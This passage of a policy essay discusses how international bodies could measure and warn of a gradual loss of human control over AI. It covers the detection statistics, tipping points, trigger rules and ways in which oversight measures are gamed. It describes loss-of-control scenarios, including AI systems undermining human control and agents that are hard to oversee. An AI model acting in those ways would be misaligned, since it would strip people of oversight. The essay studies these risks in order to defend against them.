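The panel's plans are some evidence against this. In its July report, the panel proposed briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work, and possibly on courts and financial markets. None of these topics depends on a dramatic incident, and a brief on courts could cover how often judges depart from AI advice. The panel has published only one brief, which is too few to show a pattern. But its plans include nothing on the combined loss of human influence across the economy, the state and culture. Separate briefs on each sector could leave out the links between them, which Kulveit and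 colleagues consider central.

The panel could help by publishing a short brief every spring on the same few measures, whether or not anything had happened. If it reported little change in years when the figures had barely moved, people would have a reason to trust a brief that reported a large change.

### The International AI Safety Report

A second body assesses much of the same evidence. Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. The report covers general-purpose AI and its risks, while the UN panel also covers benefits and simpler systems.

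The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out in between because the field had changed so much. The October 2025 update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November 2025 update covered technical safeguards. Their timing depended more on the calendar than on any single incident, so they are a precedent for the fixed brief described above.

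The first edition of the safety report came closer to describing slow loss of control than the UN panel has so far. It distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and stop overseeing the systems because they are too fast, too opaque or too trusted. The passive kind is very close to gradual disempowerment, but most of the section was about the active kind.

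The 2026 edition divides the subject differently, treating loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable output, and human autonomy as a systemic risk, alongside effects on jobs. The autonomy section covers people who think less critically, trust automated output too readily or grow attached to AI companions. A ministry could still have handed its decisions over to software that works perfectly, even if its staff were alert and not attached to AI, and neither category would cover that case.

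Interest in agents may widen this gap. At a February 2026 session on the report in New Delhi, Bengio singled out agents that run for long periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, which makes them harder for people to oversee, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). More autonomous agents could cause either kind of loss, by disobeying or by obeying so well that nobody monitors them.

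The two bodies are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the safety report for several of its main conclusions, including its warning that evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to use. The two warnings therefore rest on the same argument and don't give governments independent confirmation.

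In August 2024, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, including researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, proposed two partly overlapping tracks in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The UN would run a broad process involving its member states, and a separate group of experts would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. The tracks would coordinate but stay independent, because a body that must satisfy nearly 200 governments cannot easily report quickly or frankly.

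Neither track alone is suited to assessing slow loss of control. The work needs the UN's breadth, because the evidence is in welfare offices and banks all over the world, and the expert report's annual schedule and bluntness. The UN panel could take it on by using its power to create working groups. One group could cover the economy, the state and culture together and write a measurement manual, as the example of the IPCC's task force suggests. It is debatable whether writing methods counts as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Reviewing the methods already in use and identifying which are good enough to copy would fit that description more clearly.

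### Criticism of the panel

The panel describes AI systems as machines that broadly "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems. He traces the change through official definitions since 2019, when the OECD still referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase that has since disappeared. Salvaggio expects the omission to carry over into the policies that governments base on the report.

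The panel's defenders could reply that the panel, in the same document, calls design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm, a statement Salvaggio himself quotes. The panel also says there that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. A definition also has to cover systems whose behaviour nobody specified in detail, and "human-defined" describes those poorly.

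Salvaggio's point is still a useful warning for a monitoring body. In gradual disempowerment, people take every step, from the manager who lets software settle routine claims to the minister who cuts the assessors' posts. A body that thinks of machines as the actors would tend to count what the machines do. It would get closer to what a government needs to know by starting with the people who delegate, and asking who approved each step and whether that person could undo it.

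Others doubt the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The founding resolution requires candidates to disclose such conflicts, and members to keep disclosing them after appointment. Voluntary contributions must also be public, and the July report names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Members also promise not to take instructions from anyone.

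Disclosure lets readers look for bias but does not remove it. The panel's dependence on company data may be the harder problem. A developer that can choose which usage figures to release can shape the panel's findings even if all forty scientists are honest and every donor is beyond reproach.

### Whether governments should approve the findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had full discretion over the text of its July report, which no government approved. The report represents a broad consensus among the panel's members and commits no one else. The safety report and the scientific assessment of ozone work in much the same way. Among these bodies, only the IPCC asks governments to agree to every line of its summary.

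Governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. A minister whose delegation accepted a sentence about sea level rise cannot easily call it foreign propaganda at the next negotiation. The AI panel's findings lack this advantage. The US government, which opposed the panel's appointment, has accepted none of them and can ignore them with little consequence.

Government approval slows an assessment. The IPCC spent four years drafting its 2021 report, then three more months on government review and the approval session. In three months, AI developers can replace the models that a report describes. The IPCC also works by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a session. The AI panel might not have produced its preliminary report if it had needed every government's consent in July.

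Government approval can also make a summary less candid. The IPCC's draft summary on limiting climate change included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments removed them at a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Comparisons between countries would be central to any assessment of human control, and governments would be editing sentences about their own offices. Suppose a draft summary named six countries whose officials caught fewer than a third of planted errors. Each of the six delegations would have a reason to ask for a regional average instead, and the other delegations might agree in the hope of the same favour next time.

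Governments might get some of this acceptance with fewer drawbacks by following the ozone treaty's example. The treaty's members negotiated the list of chemicals, the weight given to each and the duty to report, then left scientists to assess the results. Governments that wanted to monitor human control of AI could likewise approve an assessment's outline and the definitions used in its indicators, line by line if they liked. Experts would write the findings and have to answer governments' comments in public. A delegation could still object to its country's figure, but its government would already have agreed to the definitions used to produce it.

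## How late a warning would come and whether anyone would act on it

Even if governments agreed on definitions and left the findings to experts, they would learn about a loss of human influence some time after it happened. Countries first have to set up an indicator and collect enough readings to tell a trend from chance. They then have to publish the readings, have experts assess them, and decide what to do. AI keeps changing in the meantime.

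### How far AI moves while a panel gets started

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report 22 months after UN advisers recommended creating such a body. The panel cited a study of certain software tasks, which found that the length of task leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double about 3 to 5.5 times in 22 months. If the best system could do a one-hour task when the advisers made their recommendation, the best system when the report came out could do a task of about 9 to 45 hours.

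People need not lose influence as fast as AI improves. The panel separates what AI can do from who has access to it, who builds it into their work, how it spreads and what economic results follow. High upfront costs, uncertain returns and resistance to change can slow adoption. For example, a court that keeps AI out of sentencing loses no influence over sentences, however capable the models become.

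Human influence can also fall while AI capability stays the same. Spanish police kept the automatic risk score in about 95% of cases, even though the score came from a fairly simple formula. An office might resist AI for years and then hand over most of its decisions in a month, because its experienced staff retire or a supplier switches on a new feature. Monitors could use forecasts of AI capability to decide where to look first, but they would still have to measure human influence separately.

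### How long a slow drift stays hidden

In an example with invented numbers, a ministry plants 600 errors a year among the AI recommendations that its benefits officials review. The officials catch 60% of them at first, and their true catch rate then falls by 1 percentage point a year. With 600 planted errors, chance alone makes the yearly results vary around the true rate with a standard deviation of about 2 points, twice the annual decline.

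To find the drift, a statistician would fit a straight line through the yearly results. If the noise in each year is independent of the noise in other years, the uncertainty of the line's slope is

standard error = 2 × √(12 / (n³ − n))

where n is the number of annual readings. A common rule of thumb treats a slope as real once it is at least twice its standard error.

| Annual readings | Years from first to last | Standard error of the slope | True slope divided by its error |
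|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The ministry therefore needs about six readings, spanning five years, and by then its officials catch 55% of the errors. Even six readings may not be enough, because noise can flatten the fitted line as easily as steepen it. The drift has only a little over a 50% chance of passing the test after six readings, and close to a 90% chance after eight.

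Reporting more often helps only if the ministry also collects more data. With the same noise in each result, it would need 15 quarterly results, which span three and a half years, but it would have to plant 600 errors every quarter to keep the noise that low. If it divided the original 600 among the four quarters, each result would be twice as noisy, and it would need 24 results, which span nearly six years.

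A faster drift would be detected sooner, so the speed of the drift has little effect on how far the office's catch rate falls before detection. A drift of 2 points a year would take four annual readings to detect, by which time the catch rate would have fallen by 6 points. A drift of half a point a year would take ten readings, with a fall of 4.5 points. The fall in the original example was 5 points.

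Countries could shorten the wait by pooling their results. If nine countries ran the same test and all had the same drift, the noise in their average would be a third as large as in one country's results, and three annual readings would reveal the drift after two years instead of five. This is a strong argument for harmonised statistics, but it depends on the countries' noise being independent. If all nine used the same AI model, an update could move their results together.

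### What makes the wait longer

Changing an indicator's definition can undo years of data collection. If the ministry changes what counts as a caught error halfway through, and nobody knows how much that change affected the results, the statistician has to estimate the size of the jump as well as the slope. The ministry would then need ten annual readings, spanning nine years. Anthropic's switch from approval prompts to an automated check caused this kind of break in the override rate.

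When climate researchers change a method, they recalculate the whole record, which helps keep the years comparable. In Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), Hausfather and Friedlingstein explain that estimates of past fossil emissions are now around 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than in the previous edition, largely because researchers now think that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide. The revision is about twice as large as the fall in emissions they project for 2026, so comparing the new figure for 2026 with the old figure for 2025 would show a rise.

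Noise can also carry over from one reading to the next. A new manager or a bad software update might lower an office's catch rate for two or three years. If the noise in neighbouring years has a correlation of 0.5, the ministry needs seven annual readings instead of six. If a statistician wrongly assumed the noise was independent, the chance of a false alarm (a "significant" trend in either direction across six readings with no real drift) would be about 9% instead of 5%. Quarterly readings would then save hardly any time, because results from the same year would share most of their noise.

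The sums below total the time taken by every step in two hypothetical systems. The times are invented, though most are in line with the cases described earlier. The slow system develops a new international statistic and reads it once a year. The fast one starts with a few willing countries, plants more errors each quarter and has a response ready in advance.

| Step | Slow system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|
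| Set up the indicator | 4 years | 1 year |
| Collect until the drift is visible | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Publish the last reading | 1 year | 1 month |
| Assess it | 1 year | 3 months |
| Decide | 2 years | 2 months |
| Total | 13 years | 5 years |

Collecting data takes longer than any other step in both systems, so speeding up only the expert reports would save little time. If countries began collecting before the drift started, set-up time would not delay the warning. That favours starting soon with a rough indicator, provided that countries keep the raw records and can recalculate the series when they improve the indicator.

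### Thirty-one years of climate findings

Climate science gives some idea of how long it takes to become certain about a slow change. In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) noted that its first report contained little observational evidence of a detectable human influence on the climate. Its conclusions then became firmer with almost every report.

| Assessment | Conclusion about human influence |
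|---|---|
| 1990 | Little observational evidence of a detectable influence |
| 1995 | A "discernible" influence, on the balance of evidence |
| 2001 | Likely the cause of most warming over the last 50 years |
| 2007 | Very likely the cause of most warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Extremely likely the dominant cause of that warming |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" |

Scientists were certain that the climate was warming well before they were certain of the cause. The IPCC's 2007 report called the warming unequivocal, according to Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021). The IPCC first applied that word to human influence in 2021, in its *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements*.

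To establish the cause, researchers compared the observed pattern of warming with the patterns that different causes would produce. Simulations that included only natural influences, such as volcanoes and the sun, could not explain the warming in the second half of the 20th century, but those that added greenhouse gases and sulphate particles could. By 2001 researchers had also checked that their result held even if natural variability had at least twice the variance the models suggested. The same precaution in the ministry's example would raise the number of annual readings from six to eight.

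A monitor of human control would face the same two tasks. The fall in labour's share of US income is well documented, but it began long before modern AI. To attribute a loss of influence to AI, researchers would have to show that it appeared in offices soon after they adopted AI, and did not appear in similar offices that had not adopted it. They would need records from both kinds of office, including from before adoption.

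Governments acted on climate change before the science was certain. They used the IPCC's 1990 report as a basis for the UN climate convention of 1992, and the second assessment provided key input to the negotiations for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol (IPCC, 2007). Both treaties came before the IPCC had judged it even "likely" that people had caused most of the recent warming.

Emissions kept rising anyway, and those from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from land-use changes such as deforestation, will reach 43.3 billion tonnes this year, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Their growth has slowed, though, from 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 to 0.3% a year in the decade to 2025. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet about two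 thirds of the increase in energy demand.

Some of the slowdown came from cheaper clean technology rather than the IPCC. But the sequence suggests that lack of evidence was not the main obstacle after the mid-1990s. If AI followed the same course, detecting the loss of human influence five years earlier might bring the treaties forward by five years and the results by much less.

A single good year can also be misleading. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, said that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it. Similarly, if a ministry's officials catch more errors in a year when its AI supplier has a long outage, the ministry should not assume that the improvement will last.

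### Tipping points and early warning signals

The straight line in the ministry's example assumes that influence declines steadily. Influence might instead fall to a tipping point, beyond which a system moves into a different state and does not easily return. In the welfare office, that point might be the day the last official who can train a replacement leaves. Until then the ministry can rebuild its staff by hiring, but afterwards it has to work out from old files how to assess a claim.

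Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for early warnings of feedback loops between the economy, culture and the state. Researchers who study ecosystems and the climate have tried for years to find such warnings in the readings themselves. The best-known signal is critical slowing down, which *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains with a simple model. As a system nears some kinds of tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances:

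next deviation = a × current deviation + new disturbance

If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one period. If a rises to 0.9, it takes between six and seven periods for half to go. Each reading then resembles the one before it more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. New disturbances also add to what remains of old ones, so the variance of the readings is about four times as large. In principle, an analyst could see both changes before the system tips.

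In practice the signals produce false alarms. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), variance and autocorrelation can both increase in a system with no tipping point, because the noise is correlated and changes over time. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) considers systems that collapse by chance. Just before such a collapse, a random run of readings moves away from the normal state and raises both statistics, even though the system has not become less stable. A researcher who studied only collapsed systems would wrongly count this as a successful warning. Someone who studied only welfare offices that had suffered a scandal could make the same mistake.

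The signals can also fail to appear. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that stable parts of a complex system can mask the growing variance and autocorrelation in the part about to tip. A national average could similarly hide trouble in a few critical offices if most others were stable. Even a closely observed system may give no usable signal. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports this for collapsing honey bee colonies, and cites earlier work in which the method falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice.

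Methods that estimate autocorrelation need far more readings than AI monitors have. With ten annual results, the margin of error on an autocorrelation of 0.5 is more than 0.5 in either direction, so nobody could tell a stable office from one close to tipping. It would be better to measure recovery directly, which ministries can do safely by switching off an office's AI for a few days and timing how long officials take to clear the resulting backlog. If they took four days one year and nine days two years later, for a similar number of claims, the ministry would have evidence of slower recovery. It should still investigate before drawing a conclusion, since staff illness could have caused the delay.

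### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A monitoring system would be especially vulnerable to this problem because governments would want to respond to the numbers it published.

Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 4% of benefit claims and officials catch half of them, so they override 2% of its recommendations. A newspaper accuses the officials of deferring to the system, and the minister orders them to override at least 5%. The officials are no better at finding errors than before, so they meet the target by also rejecting 3 correct recommendations in every 100 claims.

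| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 5% |
| AI errors that officials miss, as a share of claims | 2% | 2% |
| Correct recommendations that officials reverse, as a share of claims | 0% | 3% |
| Claims with a wrong result | 2% | 5% |

The ministry would report more human control even though wrong decisions had more than doubled. A target for seeded-error tests would be harder to meet dishonestly, but an office that planted its own errors could choose obvious ones.

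Competition strengthens the incentive to cheat. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value companies lose to a restriction on AI, the harder they will try to get around it, regardless of the law. They also cite AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 argument that machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. A company could use AI to find the cheapest way to pass an oversight test, just as it uses AI to cut fuel costs.

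Testers of AI models have a similar problem, because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test. The UN panel reports that testers increasingly keep their questions private. Inspectors could write the planted errors themselves and replace them every year. They could also reserve a few indicators for monitoring, without rewards or penalties, to check whether the official targets still measured anything. No arrangement would remove the problem completely, because once an office learns that an indicator can cause a scandal, it has a reason to improve that indicator even without penalties.

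### Acting on incomplete evidence

The longer governments wait for reliable evidence, the less they may be able to do with it. The UN panel calls this the evidence dilemma, and the UN (2026) presented it as a crucial challenge for decision-makers when it released the report. The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and the responses it lists include better tests and continuous measurement of AI systems after release.

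Better data would shorten the wait but not remove it, so governments also have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. That depends on how much acting early costs compared with acting late. Suppose keeping ten experienced assessors in a welfare office costs 1 unit, and rebuilding their skill after they have left would cost 5. Suppose also that the ministry will need that skill only if a suspected drift is real. Keeping the assessors is then cheaper on average once the probability of a real drift exceeds 20%, so a ministry that insisted on being 95% sure would wait too long. If keeping them cost 4 units instead, the probability would have to exceed 80%.

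Governments should therefore take cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence and save expensive ones for stronger evidence. They could agree in advance on what would trigger each step. The ministry in the illustration might adopt these rules for its catch rate.

| Trigger | What the ministry must do |
|---|---|
| One result below 57% | Repeat the test at once with 600 new planted errors |
| The repeat is also below 57% | Stop further automation and let outside inspectors examine the office |
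| Inspectors find that officials can no longer assess claims reliably | Return the most serious claims to trained assessors and start hiring |

If the true rate stayed at 60%, an office's result would have about a 7% chance of falling below 57% by luck in any year. Among 30 countries, that would cause about two false alarms a year, but each would require only a repeat test. Two unlucky results in a row would occur in one of the 30 countries about every seven or eight years. If the true rate fell by a point a year, the first trigger would have about a 70% chance of going off within three years, well before the statistician could confirm the trend.

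Triggers agreed in advance also stop a minister who sees a bad figure from deciding that it never mattered. But the number 57 is arbitrary, and once offices know it, they may aim for 58. A trigger also achieves little if nobody has the money or authority to carry out the response.

Some AI companies have begun to limit the release of models that exceed internal risk thresholds, which is the nearest working example of a preset trigger for action. These thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, so they would not apply if a welfare office handed over its claims to software without such capabilities. The UN panel notes that the companies also define the thresholds themselves, without outside verification. A ministry that set and checked its own trigger for human oversight would have the same conflict of interest.

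Moon and Boudreaux propose a different kind of threshold, a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. They want policymakers to consider it for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure, and suggest basing the minimum on what each domain needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

A rule setting a minimum number of human board members avoids the statistical delay, because an inspector can read the board's composition from its rules on the day it changes. But the minimum has to be based on who can win a vote. If the rule only required people to hold 40% of the seats on a five-member board, three AI members could decide every majority vote. Requiring that AI members cannot win without a person's vote would reserve at least three seats for people. Either rule could be met without giving people real control if the human members approved whatever the AI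 proposed, or if an AI system chose the options. The minimum would therefore also need seeded-error tests, which bring back some of the delay.

Faster publication could help with the remaining steps, and the UN panel plans to update its findings throughout the year. In the slow system above, a rolling update that cut the assessment from a year to three months would save nine months out of thirteen years. The saving would matter more in a fast-moving case, such as a supplier replacing the model behind thousands of offices at once. Frequent updates also create more chances to mistake random variation for a real trend. If the panel tested 20 stable indicators every quarter and accepted a 5% risk of error on each, it would announce about four false trends a year. It could reduce that number by publishing every reading but changing its conclusion only when an agreed test had been met.

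### Would societies correct the drift anyway?

One objection is that shared indicators and periodic assessments are unnecessary because people would notice that they were losing influence and fight back. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the most detailed case for this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control describe feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it.

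Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could interrupt the drift. People act on how they interpret a technology, whatever its measurable effects, just as depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Shared fears can turn into organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom.

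Countries may also diverge. The European Union has stronger traditions of worker protection and market regulation than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects branching paths, with reversals and sudden breaks, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss of control. He even expects that fear of a coming technological breakthrough could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development before the breakthrough happens.

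These mechanisms make a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but societies might still correct the wrong thing or act too late. Jedlička himself writes that public beliefs about who caused layoffs may matter more than the actual cause. A campaign could force companies to keep call-centre staff while few people noticed software taking over benefit claims. People also need to know they have lost something before they will resist. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, incomes rise and services improve, so few people may be angry enough to organise.

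Jedlička also makes concessions that weaken the objection. The textile workers' direct impact was short-lived. Some dangers of a technology become visible only after it is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. Past societies' success in correcting their mistakes may reflect survivorship bias, and AI could still take control permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Measurement would be most useful during that period.

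Most of the proposed indicators track decisions that people hand over to AI. His critique suggests that monitors should also count the decisions people take back, for example through strikes, court rulings, new laws or cancelled contracts. If offices in a country automated 50 kinds of decision in a year and restored human judgement in 45, the net change would be small, and counting only the 50 would raise a false alarm. Researchers could also compare countries that limited AI with countries that did not, as long as both used the same definitions.

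### Would a warning change anything?

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could fully understand the danger and continue anyway, because firms and countries that held back would still lose out to their rivals. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control. Losing influence could also make it harder for people to correct course, since voters could do little with an alarming report that arrived after their votes had stopped mattering.

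The climate record gives some reason to doubt that anyone would act on a warning, since emissions rose for decades after the first ones. The ozone treaty is a more encouraging precedent. Emissions of CFC-11 fell quickly after air samples revealed that they had been rising, but governments had already agreed on the limit, and industry had substitutes for the gas. A warning about loss of human control would be easier to act on if AI tools that left important choices to people cost little more than tools that did not.

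In arms control, measurement can help rivals who do not trust each other. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without opening either one. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they appear. They add that negotiations are slow, so the technology may have changed before diplomats finish.

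Fujimoto and Benz also describe confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without requiring agreed limits. Two governments could begin by exchanging their seeded-error results for courts and benefits offices and letting each other's researchers check a sample. Neither would have to give up any use of AI. If they later wanted to negotiate a minimum level of human review, they would already have a shared measure and some experience of how honestly the other side reported.

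Competition is also stronger for some decisions than for others. A trading firm that waited for a person to approve each order would soon lose money to faster rivals, and an army that did the same might fear defeat. A country that keeps trained people in charge of housing benefit pays some extra salaries, but its neighbours gain little from its slower decisions. A government could therefore act on a warning about benefit claims even if every other government ignored it. The same warning about trading or weapons might achieve nothing until several governments agreed to respond together.
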